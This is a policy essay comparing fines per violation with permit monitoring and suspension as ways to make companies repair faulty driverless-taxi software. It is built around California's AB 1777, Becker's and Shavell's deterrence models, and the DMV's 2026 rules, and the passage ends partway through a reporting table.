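# Penalties versus surveillance as ways to make developers correct deployed AI systems

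## Two ways to make a developer repair a misbehaving AI system

When an AI system in public use keeps breaking the law, the cause is often a software defect that usually only the company that built the system can fix. Governments have two main ways to make the company fix it. They can fine the company for each violation, or they can require a permit to operate the system, monitor the system, and restrict or suspend the permit while the problem lasts. They can also do both. Driverless taxis are a useful example for studying this choice because they break ordinary traffic laws and, in California, need a state permit to operate. In 2024 California's legislature set out to fine the companies behind them but then decided against it.

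### From a ticket to a notice

It was unclear whether San Francisco police could ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, and whom the ticket would name. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), an April staff analysis, lists this as an open question. Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco in the State Assembly, wrote Assembly Bill 1777 partly to answer it.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) changed several times between January and May 2024. The January version only stated an intent that a car that broke the traffic code should receive fines and points "in the same manner as a human driver", and that the company holding the permit should pay. In March the Legislature amended the bill so that police would cite the company itself. The April version also required the company to fix any software error behind a violation within 60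 days of a conviction, and allowed the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, to limit where, when and how fast the cars drove. In May the Legislature removed those limits but kept the citation and the 60-day duty. The Assembly passed that version by 72 votes to none, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024).

On 23 August, eight days before the session ended, an amendment requested by the California governor's administration removed the citation. Under the new text, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may write a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must give to the DMV within 72 hours. The final act, which the governor signed on 27 September, attaches no fine to the notice and contains no 60-day repair duty. Under the act, a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

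Ting had argued in the spring for treating a driverless car as though a person were driving it. In August he told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that tickets would just become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies. Human drivers dread points on their record, he said, but the robotaxi company Waymo would face no "You get three points and you're out of business." He wanted the DMV to learn what was going wrong on the streets, and said he was not doing this "so I can fine the companies."

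The cost-of-business argument is weaker than it sounds, because a legislature can set a higher fine for Waymo than for a commuter. Ting's remark about points is a stronger argument. Tickets matter to drivers partly because a driver who gets enough of them loses their license. The January statement of intent called for points as well as fines, but the later versions, under which police would cite the company, left out points. That omission is a reason to connect fines to the permit, though not obviously a reason to drop the fines.

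The Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, also objected. Writing for the Council on 2 August, Jasperson (2024) called the traffic-court plan "not operationally viable". Traffic penalties are for individuals, he wrote. When a driver ignores a ticket, the state can suspend a license, garnish wages or intercept a tax refund, but it was not clear how those tools would apply to a company. He added that a company might not see the citation before the court began proceedings for failure to appear. Meanwhile, the malfunction would keep leading to citations, and cars would endanger the public for longer than if an agency dealt with the problem directly. Jasperson withdrew the Council's opposition on 28 August, five days after the amendment, because the bill no longer involved the courts.

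Much of this is an objection to traffic courts rather than to fines, which an agency can impose without a criminal court. David Sforza, the Assembly committee's consultant, suggested after the amendment that the DMV might ask the Legislature for that power as a deterrent. The worry about unpaid tickets also looks weak for robotaxi companies. Jasperson conceded that the DMV probably has accurate details for them, and a company that needs a state permit has good reason to pay what it owes the state. The point about delay is harder to answer, because even the 60-day repair duty would have started only after the slow process of getting a conviction or judgment.

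The Teamsters, the union that represents commercial drivers, thought the amendment gave the companies a privilege. Peter Finn, a vice president of the union, told Mission Local that ordinary Californians who make driving mistakes would surely also like "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket", and called it crazy to favor robots and their corporate owners over working people. In its formal objection, the union gave the example of driving down the wrong side of a road, for which a person can face a misdemeanor or even a felony charge, while a company whose car does the same gets a notice. The Teamsters have an interest in the matter, since driverless vehicles threaten their members' jobs, but the inequality they described was real.

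Other groups seem to have read the change the same way. In CalMatters's record, the opponents on 12 August included Tesla, three companies developing driverless trucks and the Judicial Council. By 29 August, all of these had dropped off the list, the state labor federation and the Consumer Federation of California had joined it, and the Consumer Attorneys of California had switched from support to opposition. These shifts are imperfect evidence about tickets in particular, because the same amendments also dropped a signaling device that the industry said nobody had invented. The main industry association stayed opposed throughout. Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and a persistent critic of the robotaxis, was disappointed by the loss of tickets. He still called the bill a step in the right direction because the state would finally collect data that the companies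 had kept to themselves.

The final votes were 23 to 9 in the Senate and 41 to 1 in the Assembly. Randy Chinn, the Senate's analyst, wrote that the amended bill would inform the DMV of violations instead of punishing them, on the assumption that the agency would then order repairs. He was not confident that it would, noting that the DMV had not been an active regulator of driverless cars and that the bill set no deadline for the rules that would bring the notices into force.

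### The terms of the comparison

The *developer* is the company that builds an AI system, updates it and is responsible for it. Vehicle laws use the term "manufacturer", and California's definition includes a company that installs its driving system in a car somebody else made. A *violation* is one instance in which the system breaks a legal rule, such as one illegal turn by one car. The *fault* is the underlying defect in the system. One fault can cause thousands of violations, or none until a situation triggers it.

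A *per-violation penalty* is a fine for each violation that the authorities detect and prove. The *detection probability* is the chance that the authorities learn of a given violation, and the *expected penalty* is the fine multiplied by the chance that they impose it. If they impose a $1,000 fine for one violation in every hundred, each violation costs the developer $10 on average.

An *operating permit* is the government permission required to test or use the system in public. *Permit monitoring* is continuing surveillance of the system through reports, data requests and outside observation, with the permit at stake. The regulator can respond with an *operational restriction*, such as a smaller fleet or a ban from certain roads, or with a *suspension*, which withdraws the permit until the regulator is satisfied. When the Legislature debated Ting's bill, the DMV could only suspend or revoke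 permits. Its April 2026 rules added operational restrictions.

California's notice of noncompliance works as a form of permit monitoring, although it resembles a ticket because a police officer writes one for each violation observed. The notice carries no penalty by itself, and any force it has comes from what the DMV may do next. Sforza pointed out that the bill did not state what would happen to a company that received a notice, or to one that failed to pass a notice on.

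Tickets and permits overlapped more than the August debate suggested. To get a permit to carry paying passengers, a developer had to certify that its cars could obey all the rules of the road. The Assembly Committee on Transportation noted in April that any citable offense would therefore, in theory, prove that the developer had violated its permit. A single observation by an officer could support a fine, a restriction or both.

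### How AI faults differ from bad driving

Traffic law developed for individual drivers, each with their own habits. If a speeding ticket works, the driver who gets it slows down, while everyone else drives as before.

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals and Waymo cars stopped on the roads, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Human drivers also make mistakes at dead signals, but they don't all respond in the same way. Two years earlier, activists had immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, a method that worked on car after car.

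A fault is easier to detect when many cars share it. Suppose that 1,000 cars have the same fault and that each meets the situation that triggers it once every ten days. The fleet then commits about 100 violations a day. If the authorities detect each violation with a probability of 1 percent, they will miss 99 in every 100, and most fines will go uncollected. But the chance that they notice at least one of the 300 violations in the first three days is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. They are very likely to learn that something is wrong long before they could count how often it happens.

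That figure depends on each violation having the same, independent chance of being detected, which is not true of real violations. In 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that most of the unplanned stops reported to the city happened late at night, when few people were around to see them. A fault that appears only on empty streets could last a long time. Someone also has to recognize that illegal turns on different days have the same cause, which is hard for a police officer at the roadside.

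The developer's control over the fleet is just as centralized. After the power cut, Waymo updated its cars to help them handle dark signals. To improve how human drivers handle a blackout, a city would have to teach hundreds of thousands of them. Ting's bill relies on the same central control to let emergency services redirect a whole fleet, which they could not do with every human driver in a city. Firefighters or police may send the developer a message marking off an area, and the developer must within two minutes direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

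This makes a delayed repair harder to excuse, but some repairs are still difficult. Engineers may need weeks to find the cause of a rare failure, and a hasty update can introduce a new fault across the whole fleet as quickly as it removes the old one. A deadline such as the 60 days in the spring versions of the bill has to allow for both problems.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. An officer sees a car turn where it should not, but the developer has the camera footage, the sensor data and the software's record of what it detected, along with the same records from every other car in the fleet. Regulators often have far less. The Assembly Committee on Transportation found that San Francisco knew of many blocked lanes and stalled cars only because people had called 911, and that the companies had not reported these incidents to the DMV. This was partly because developers had to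 report "disengagements", when the automated driving gave way to a human, only for cars on a testing permit. Even for those cars, companies did not count cases in which a remote operator took over an empty car. As late as June 2026, the committee wrote that the DMV had known of stalled cars only through social media and news reports.

Police cannot fine a violation that nobody reports, and the DMV cannot restrict a permit over a pattern it doesn't know about. The notice of noncompliance helps somewhat, because someone outside the company witnesses the violation. But under the act the developer delivers the notice to the DMV, although Ting told Mission Local that it "goes directly to the DMV". The DMV therefore depends on the company to forward evidence against itself.

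### Correction, punishment and compensation

People in the AB 1777 debate often failed to address one another's arguments because they wanted different things from the law. The Teamsters wanted people and corporations to be punished equally for breaking traffic rules. By August, Ting wanted the cars to stop breaking them. Someone injured by a driverless car may care more about getting money for medical bills.

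*Punishment* imposes a cost on the developer for what its system did. *Compensation* pays the victim for the harm. *Correction* removes the fault from every copy of the system still in use. Any of these can happen without the others. A developer can pay a fine without changing its software, or repair a fault before any authority has heard of it. Cruise, another robotaxi company, settled for between $8 million and $12 million with a pedestrian whom one of its cars had dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023. Such a payment does not by itself change how the company's cars drive.

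Correction is the measure that matters when comparing fines with permit monitoring, but it is the hardest of the three to verify. Fines and settlements leave records. A repaired fault leaves an absence of violations, which could also mean that the triggering situation hasn't come up again or that nobody was watching when it did. Someone has to test the updated system in the situation that caused the trouble, or in a good simulation of it, because announcing an update doesn't show that it fixed the fault.

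Restrictions on a permit can also stop the violations even if the developer doesn't repair the fault. On 17 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving across the United States. It had been using freeways in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), three of which, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, are outside California and the DMV's authority. While the pause lasts, Waymo's cars can't commit violations on freeways in any of these areas, whether or not Waymo has repaired anything.

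## The case for a fine on every violation

Economists who favor fines think a company should treat the harm its cars do as a cost, like electricity or tires, and reduce it wherever that is cheaper than paying for it. Phil Ting meant it as a criticism when he said tickets would become a cost of doing business for robotaxi companies, but these economists would accept the description. They would object instead that an ordinary traffic ticket is too small.

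### Fines as prices

In the model set out in *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 essay by the economist Becker (1974), people choose to break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources in some other way. Suppose that an offense leaves someone with income Y, that p is the chance of a conviction and that f is the fine. The expected value of the offense is then p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U measures how much the person values each outcome. Raising either p or f lowers that value, so fewer people offend. The model doesn't require a theory of criminal character, so it is easy to apply to a company, whose managers routinely compare costs.

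Becker then asked how many offenses a society should tolerate. He added up the harm to victims (minus whatever offenders gain), the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of the punishments. A prison sentence increases the total, because the state has to pay guards and the prisoner can't work. A fine mostly moves money from the offender to everyone else. He concluded that governments should use fines wherever feasible. If enforcement were free and every offender paid, the best fine would equal the harm from one more offense. Where enforcement costs money, he would add the cost of catching the offender to the fine.

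The same reasoning counts against suspending a permit. The company loses fares during a suspension, but passengers also lose their rides, and nobody receives what they lose.

In practice the authorities miss most violations, so the fine has to be larger than the harm. Let h be the harm from one violation and p the chance that the authorities detect it and impose the fine f. For the developer to bear the full harm on average, the expected penalty, p × f, has to equal h, so f = h / p. If an illegal turn does $200 of harm in delay and danger to other people, and the authorities catch one turn in ten, the right fine is $2,000. With a lower fine, the developer would leave some faults in place even though they do more harm than the repairs would cost. With a higher fine, it might spend more on repairs than they are worth, or withdraw a service that people value.

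Becker noticed that this formula lets the state halve the detection probability, double the fine and get the same behavior, if offenders care only about the average. The state could save a lot on policing by catching very few offenders and imposing ruinous fines on them. But he pointed out that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, and that society may dislike treating people who get caught so differently from people who don't. He also cited evidence that criminals respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his model means that they like taking risks.

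A human driver who makes one illegal turn pays either $2,000 or nothing, but for a developer with a large fleet the risk averages out. Suppose its cars commit 10,000 violations a year and each has an independent 10 percent chance of leading to a fine. In about nineteen years out of twenty, the developer will pay between 940 and 1,060 fines. It can budget for that as it would for insurance, so its managers' attitude to risk hardly matters.

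The averaging also makes a large fine fairer when it is imposed on a company than on a person. A driver fined $2,000 for a single turn is in effect paying for nine other drivers whom the police missed, while a robotaxi company fined the same amount is paying for nine other turns by its own cars.

### When a repair pays

Becker's offender decides about one offense at a time. A developer with a software fault makes one decision that covers thousands of violations, because a single repair prevents all of them. Suppose that the fault causes N violations a year, that the authorities detect each with probability p and charge f for it, and that the repair costs F. A developer that looks one year ahead saves money by repairing the fault when

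p × N × f > F.

Suppose a fault causes 10,000 violations a year and costs $2 million to repair. The authorities detect a tenth of the violations and fine the developer $115 for each one, about the size of an ordinary ticket. The developer expects to pay $115,000 a year, so it does not repair the fault. Better detection would not change that decision, because even if the authorities caught every violation, the fines would total only $1.15 million a year.

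| Fine | Detection probability | Expected yearly bill | Does a $2 million repair pay within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115 | 10% | $115,000 | No |
| $115 | 100% | $1.15 million | No |
| $2,000 | 10% | $2 million | Break-even |
| $2,500 | 10% | $2.5 million | Yes |

The one-year horizon affects the results in some of these rows. A developer expecting to use the same software for two years would repair the fault if the authorities caught every violation, because it would otherwise pay $2.3 million. At 10 percent detection, the repair would take more than 17 years to pay for itself, and few developers will plan to run today's software that long.

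The inequality does not include the company's wealth, so a billion-dollar company and a modest one with the same fault, repair cost and fines have the same reason to act. If Waymo should pay more than a commuter for the same turn, its wealth is not the reason. Becker thought that fines should depend on the harm and the cost of enforcement rather than the offender's income. He disagreed with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted a fine to take a fixed share of the offender's fortune. Bentham's rule makes sense if the punishment is meant to hurt everyone equally, but to get a fault repaired, the fines only need to cost the company more than the repair.

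Under the harm-divided-by-probability rule, f = h / p, so the developer's expected yearly fines, p × N × f, equal N × h, the total harm that the fault does in a year. The developer therefore repairs the fault when that harm exceeds the cost of the repair. In the example, the $2,000 threshold corresponds to a harm of $200 per violation. If each violation did only $50 of harm, the rule would set the fine at $500, the expected fines would total $500,000 a year, and the developer would leave the fault in place. Becker would call this the right outcome, because the repair would cost four times as much as a year of the harm.

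Many people would not. If a legislature thinks that a car sold as law-abiding should obey the law whatever the repair costs, it has to charge more than h / p or order the repair directly. Becker would set the fine high enough to eliminate offenses that always do more harm than they bring in gains. Driving on the wrong side of the road is probably such an offense, but stopping in a bus lane for twenty seconds to let a passenger out may not be.

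### What supporters like about a price

A regulator who orders a repair has to decide what the repair should be, or at least when it is good enough. A fine leaves that choice to the developer, which usually knows more about its own software. Suppose the fine in the example is $2,500, so each violation costs the developer $250 on average. Its engineers find that most of the illegal turns happen at one kind of junction. Routing the cars around those junctions would cost $400,000 a year in longer trips and prevent 8,000 of the 10,000 violations. The developer would still expect to pay $500,000 in fines for the other 2,000, but the total of $900,000 is well below the $2 million for a full repair. It reroutes the cars at once, without any official having to know that the junctions were the problem. If it expects to use the software for three years or more, it also has a reason to do the full repair,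 because three years of rerouting and fines would cost $2.7 million.

This argument is strongest when one company builds the software and runs the cars, but many AI systems come from a chain of companies. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe what each company tends to know. The company that trains a model knows its limitations and common failures, but not how customers will use it. A second company, often smaller and less technically able, adapts it for a particular purpose. The bank or insurer that uses the system understands its own business best but may never hear about weaknesses the other companies have found, often because those companies keep them confidential. A fine on the bank may therefore punish the company least able to fix the system.

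A supporter of fines could reply that the bank can write the cost of fines into its contract with its supplier. That would help a large bank, but a small firm buying a standard product from one of a few big suppliers would probably have to accept the supplier's terms. Reed and colleagues also point out that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact, and in those cases nobody may know the cheapest repair when the first fine arrives.

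The service also keeps running while the developer works on the problem. Becker's example was antitrust law, under which American courts usually ordered companies to stop anticompetitive conduct and sometimes also fined them. He argued that a fine equal to the harm would make the order unnecessary. If the conduct did more harm than good, the companies would stop to avoid the fine; otherwise, they would continue and compensate society for the damage. The government would not need to decide in advance whether the harm outweighed the good.

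For a robotaxi company, the equivalent question is whether a fleet that makes a few hundred illegal turns a week should stay on the road. A regulator with the power to suspend the fleet has to weigh those turns against the value of the rides, and it could easily get this wrong. A company that pays for the full harm has to weigh them itself, with its own money at stake. Becker's argument depends on measuring the harm, though. He admitted that this is hard and that courts would make serious mistakes, but pointed out that they already estimate harm in many civil suits and seem to manage reasonably well. Those suits usually involve an injury that has happened. Most illegal turns injure nobody, and their harm is mainly a small risk of an accident, which is harder to put in dollars.

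Total fines rise and fall with the number of violations, without anyone having to make a new decision. If the fleet doubles and the fault remains, the fines double. If an update removes half the violations, the developer saves half its fines, whereas a developer with a suspended permit may gain nothing from a partial repair. The authorities also have to prove only that a violation happened, and can leave the developer to work out why. This matters most for AI agents, which decide how to reach a user's goal. Reed and colleagues think that a single breach by such an agent is little guide to whether it will do the same thing again. A regulator who had to prove a common fault before acting might wait a long time.

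Supporters also want companies to face the same rules as people, as the Teamsters did in California. That requires holding a company responsible for what its software does, even when no employee decided to break the law. Some regulators already take that position. Reed and colleagues describe the case of the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected that argument and held the authority responsible for using the system.

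Equal treatment is hard to combine with effective fines. The developer in the example leaves the fault in place if a robotaxi company pays the same $115 as a person. Raising the company's fine to $2,000 would make the treatment unequal, unless the state is willing to charge people $2,000 too. The best defense of the unequal fine is probably the averaging described above, because the company commits enough violations to owe the money anyway.

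Becker also answered the moral objection that fines put lawbreaking up for sale, arguing that every punishment is a price and that the price of stealing a car might be six months in jail. He mentioned a cartoon in which a police car carried a sign charging $5 for every mile per hour over the limit and inviting drivers to "pick out speed you can afford." A developer with a fleet of cars really could choose their speed by comparing fines with fares. But if $5 covered all the harm from an extra mile per hour, Becker would not object to the sign. This will not persuade someone who thinks that a traffic law forbids speeding and does not merely charge for it.

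### Fines the company cannot pay

A company can lose no more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this limit weakens deterrence when people are liable for accidents, and the logic applies equally to fines. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, so they may take too little care and may take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

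The problem is less serious for frequent small violations than for rare disasters. Suppose a robotaxi startup has $3 million and expects $20 million in fines for an illegal turn its cars keep making. It can't pay the fines, but it will make a $2 million repair because otherwise it would lose everything. Now suppose a different fault creates a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so a $2 million repair is worthwhile. But a developer with $100 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it does better financially by skipping the repair. Raising the penalty from $1 billion to $10 billion would make no difference.

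One reply is to penalize only developers that failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that this negligence rule gives a poor company a stronger incentive than a rule that makes it pay for every accident. Suppose that the company with $30,000 can spend $2,500 to reduce the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. The precaution prevents $5,000 of expected harm. If the company must pay for any accident, the precaution saves it only 5 percent of $30,000, or $1,500, so it won't spend the money. If taking proper care frees it from liability, the precaution saves it 10 percent of $30,000, or $3,000, which is more than the $2,500 it must spend. But someone then has to decide what proper care means for driving software, and a fine on every violation was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

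The state could also require every developer to carry insurance. The company would then pay for the risk in advance through its premiums, even if it could never pay for an accident itself. This works if the insurer can tell how careful the company is and charges accordingly. If it can't, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than one that might lose its own money. To judge how careful a driverless car developer is, the insurer would probably need its driving records. Insurance may be more useful for compensating victims than for paying fines, since a court may refuse to enforce a policy that covers unlawful conduct.

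A minimum asset requirement would exclude the poorest companies. That may be good, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such a rule can also exclude companies that ought to be operating. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage in a bad accident but only about $100,000 on average. An owner who could afford the $100,000 should be free to run the plant, but a $2 million asset requirement might exclude them. Making a parent company liable for its subsidiary avoids this problem when the parent is rich and can control what the subsidiary does, as with Alphabet and Waymo. This option isn't available for independent startups, which have no parent company.

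Finally, Shavell considered safety rules that a company must meet before it may operate. These work even on a company with no money, but their effectiveness depends on how well the regulator knows what to require.

### Legal caps and isolated failures

The law may cap fines below what a developer could pay. The 1965 New York statutes that Becker cited capped fines at $1,000 even for the more serious class of misdemeanor. Under that cap, the authorities in the robotaxi example would have to detect more than one in five violations for the repair to pay for itself within a year. With a $115 fine, the repair would not pay for itself in that time even if they detected every violation.

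A legislature can raise its own caps on fines, and AI laws set caps of very different sizes. But caps protect people from officials who overestimate the harm or underestimate how often they catch violations. Dividing the harm by a small probability of detection magnifies such mistakes. If officials believe that they detect 1 percent of violations but really detect 10 percent, they will charge ten times too much.

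A large fine is also hard to defend when the developer did nearly everything right. Reed and colleagues make this point about British financial regulation and European data protection law, which formally require firms to achieve certain outcomes, however difficult. In practice, regulators mainly expect firms to set up good systems for managing risk, and even a good system will sometimes fail. The researchers think this makes it difficult for regulators to justify "stringent penalties for isolated failures". Microsoft, which would benefit from lenient treatment of AI suppliers, helped to fund the research, but the observation seems right. The British data protection regulator's policy is to use stronger powers as problems become more frequent or severe, though it can use its strongest powers immediately in serious cases.

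Supporters can reasonably defend a $2,000 fine when a failure only looks isolated. If the police saw one illegal turn but the fleet made ten, the fine charges the company for all ten. This defense fails if the fleet made only one. Over many years and many developers, the fines will still match the harm on average, but that doesn't help a small company that made one mistake and paid for ten. The state could charge less for a first violation, but that would weaken the incentive to test software thoroughly before release.

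### Counting violations

The repair inequality takes N as given, but someone has to decide what counts as one violation. An illegal turn is easy to count, but a car that blocks a lane for forty minutes could count as one violation or as forty one-minute violations. If a power cut stops hundreds of cars at once, the state could fine the developer for every car, or only once for the shared software that couldn't handle the outage. The total could differ by a factor of thousands depending on the unit, so the choice of unit matters as much as the size of the fine for each violation.

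If the authorities charged once for each fault, they would have to prove which violations shared a cause, and developers would have an interest in describing several faults as one. A single charge also gives the developer no financial reason to hurry once it has paid. Charging once does have some appeal, because the developer made one mistake. The authorities could also charge for the total harm without multiplying the fine by ten, because a widely shared fault is easier to detect than any one violation.

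A daily charge deals with the last problem. In the example, a charge of about $5,500 for each day a known fault remains in the software would add up to $2 million over a year. A developer that repaired the fault in a month would pay about $165,000. The charge would have to rise with the size of the fleet, or a company with 1,000 faulty cars would pay the same as a company with ten. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, $5,500 a day comes to $5.50 per car.

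Fining each violation keeps the total penalty closest to the harm, provided that the fine depends on how the authorities learned of the violation. Suppose an illegal turn does $200 of harm, and the authorities set the fine at $2,000 to make up for the nine in ten turns that police don't see. If they then obtain the developer's complete driving records, they can prove all 10,000 violations and demand $20 million for $2 million of harm. The higher fine is no longer justified, because no violation goes undetected. To keep total fines in line with the harm, the state would have to charge $2,000 for a turn that an officer happened to see and $200 for one that it found in complete records. A developer that expected to pay $2,000 for both would have a strong reason to withhold its records.

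## The case for monitoring tied to an operating permit

A regulator can impose a fine only after someone detects and proves a violation. A regulator that issues operating permits can demand the developer's records as a condition of the permit, and it can act before it knows how many violations there have been. The developer also risks losing its future earnings, which may be worth far more than a series of fines.

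Suppose again that 1,000 cars share a fault that causes 100 violations a day, and that the authorities detect one of them. If they only issue fines, they will fine the developer about once a day and never learn of the other 99 violations. A permit regulator can respond to the first report by asking for every similar incident in the fleet's logs. If the engineers then need 30 days to write and test a repair, the fleet will commit another 3,000 violations in that time unless someone keeps it away from the places where the fault occurs. A high enough fine would give the developer a reason to do this itself, but a regulator can require it through a permit restriction even if the fine is far too low.

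### Acting before the harm

Shavell compared these two kinds of control in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, while safety regulation sets requirements that apply whether or not harm occurs. Shavell argued that regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or may never face a claim. He favored liability when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, and he thought it tends to be cheaper to run because courts get involved only after harm has happened. He concluded that many activities need both.

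A fine for each violation differs from liability because the state collects it and no victim has to sue. But like liability, it comes after the violation and fails against a company that can't pay or that nobody catches.

Both problems with penalties affect robotaxis. A fault could cause an accident too costly for the developer to pay for, and developers escape most fines because most violations happen where no officer is watching. If a near miss reveals such a fault, a regulator can keep the cars off the roads where it is dangerous, regardless of how much money the company has.

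Shavell's point about knowledge favors fines, since officials who tried to design a software repair would probably do it badly. Permit monitoring requires less of officials, because the developer chooses the repair and the regulator judges whether it worked. Judging a repair is still hard, but officials sometimes know things that developers don't. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2025) wrote to the DMV that motorcycle officers trying to close a lane kept reporting driverless cars that pulled around them. The agency doubted that developers were good judges of when their cars got in the way at an emergency.

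Monitoring also costs money even when nothing goes wrong. California's DMV charges $3,275 to process an application for a deployment permit, which a developer needs to run a commercial service. The permit doesn't expire, so there is no renewal fee, and the application fee won't pay for much surveillance. SFMTA complained that the DMV keeps all the fees while local agencies pay to adapt their own systems.

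### What the developer stands to lose

Suppose a robotaxi service sells a million rides a month at $15 each, or about $500,000 a day. A 30-day suspension would cost it $15 million. If it has a fault that costs $2 million to repair, and a repair would remove the risk of suspension, the repair pays once

q × $15 million > $2 million,

where q is the chance that the regulator would otherwise suspend the permit. The threshold is about 13 percent.

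The threshold depends on the assumptions. A suspended fleet uses less electricity and needs less cleaning, so the developer loses less than its full revenue. The loss is also smaller if the fleet is only restricted or the suspension is short.

| Sanction | Loss to the developer | Chance above which a $2 million repair pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day suspension, counting all revenue | $15 million | 13% |
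| 30-day suspension, if the developer saves $200,000 a day in running costs | $9 million | 22% |
| 30 days with half the fleet, counting all revenue | $7.5 million | 27% |
| 7-day suspension, counting all revenue | $3.5 million | 57% |

These figures understate the incentive. A developer can pay a fine and keep the fault, but a suspension normally lasts until the regulator accepts that the developer has dealt with the problem. A developer that waits and loses its permit therefore loses the $15 million and still has to pay for the repair. It is choosing between spending $2 million for certain and risking a loss of $17 million, which lowers the threshold in the first row to about 12 percent.

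But a repair rarely removes all the risk of suspension, because the fleet may have other faults. A repair that cuts the chance of suspension from 20 percent to 5 percent saves $2.25 million on average and is worth making, while one that cuts it only to 10 percent saves $1.5 million and isn't worth making.

A 20 percent chance of losing $15 million is an expected loss of $3 million. To produce the same expected loss by fining 1,000 illegal turns a year, the state would have to charge $3,000 per turn, and few legislatures would set a traffic fine that high.

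The weakness of this incentive is that it depends on the developer's earnings rather than the harm. If each illegal turn does only $50 of harm, Becker would not have the developer spend $2 million on a repair, but a 20 percent chance of suspension would still push the developer to make it. For a small company that earns $10,000 a day, the incentive may be too weak, since a 30-day suspension would cost it only $300,000. The company may wait for the suspension and then either pay for the repair or go out of business. Either way, the violations stop only after the regulator acts.

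### From a police notice to a restriction

California's rules of 28 April 2026 link a single traffic violation to the developer's permit through a series of steps. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out these steps for commercial services.

The process begins when a police officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to respond by writing a notice of noncompliance. (The Assembly Committee on Transportation gave the start date as 1 January in a June paper, but the date in the DMV's text is 1 July.) The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the license plate and confirmation that the car was driving itself. If the officer has stopped the car, they leave the notice where the registration papers are kept or give it to a company representative who comes to the scene.

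The developer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the California DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review. Both periods start when the developer receives the notice, a change the industry had asked for. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepted that a developer that never receives a notice has no duty to report it, though developers must keep their contact details accurate.

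When an officer writes a notice without stopping the car, the rules require the officer to send copies to both the DMV and the developer within 72 hours. The Assembly committee warned that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, which would leave the agency relying on the company. That concern applies only to traffic stops, where the only copy may be in the car.

Police may not write many notices. SFMTA had asked for a form with check boxes that officers could fill in on a handheld device, like an ordinary ticket. The DMV's form relied mainly on a written narrative, and SFMTA feared officers would have to return to the station to finish it. If the papers were in a locked compartment, the officer would also need a remote worker to open it. SFMTA wrote that these burdens together could make the notice something that "only appears to be a solution".

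Once the DMV knows of a notice, it can ask for the car's video, sensor data, speed and steering commands. It can also send the developer a Preliminary Information Notice, which is potentially the most useful part of the system. This notice can require the developer to identify all incidents of the same type, the software version involved and what it has done to prevent a repeat. An illegal turn seen by one officer can therefore lead to a count of similar incidents across the whole fleet. The DMV can demand a full account of the causes through a further Request for Information. It doesn't need a police notice to begin, because a credible report from the public or on social media is enough.

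The developer must make a good-faith effort to answer within a "reasonable time". The DMV proposed fixed deadlines but dropped them after commenters said they were too short. It can still demand a faster answer to a Preliminary Information Notice if it suspects an imminent hazard, and it gives running a red light as one example.

If the answers are bad enough, the DMV can restrict the fleet's operations by cutting the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or by requiring a human test driver on board. It ordinarily has to give 30 days' written notice. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the DMV must delay the restriction if it hasn't decided the case by the effective date. A fleet committing 100 violations a day could therefore commit more than 3,000 before an ordinary restriction took effect. The DMV can restrict a permit immediately, and so stop the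 harm while the developer makes the repair, only on narrower grounds, such as an imminent hazard or a misrepresentation about safety. An immediate restriction stays in force while the developer waits for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request.

To get a restriction lifted, the developer submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. When the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. Developers had complained that the draft rules gave them no clear way to get restrictions lifted. The final rules provide one, but they don't specify what test the repaired software must pass or how soon the DMV must decide.

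Evidence that a repair has worked may be hard to produce. A fault that appears on average once a month has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a given month even if nobody has repaired it. It would take three months without the fault to bring that chance down to 5 percent. And if the DMV has kept the cars off the roads that trigger the fault, its absence during that time isn't evidence of a repair. The developer would have to rely on simulation or private test tracks, or return to those roads with test drivers. The test-driver requirement is therefore more useful than it looks, because it lets the cars meet the difficult situation again with someone there to prevent an accident.

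### What developers must now report

Police notices are only one source of information. A developer with a deployment permit must also report regularly to the DMV:

| Subject | When |
|---|---|
| Crashes in California | On the timetable of the federal crash-reporting order, even if the federal government withdraws it |
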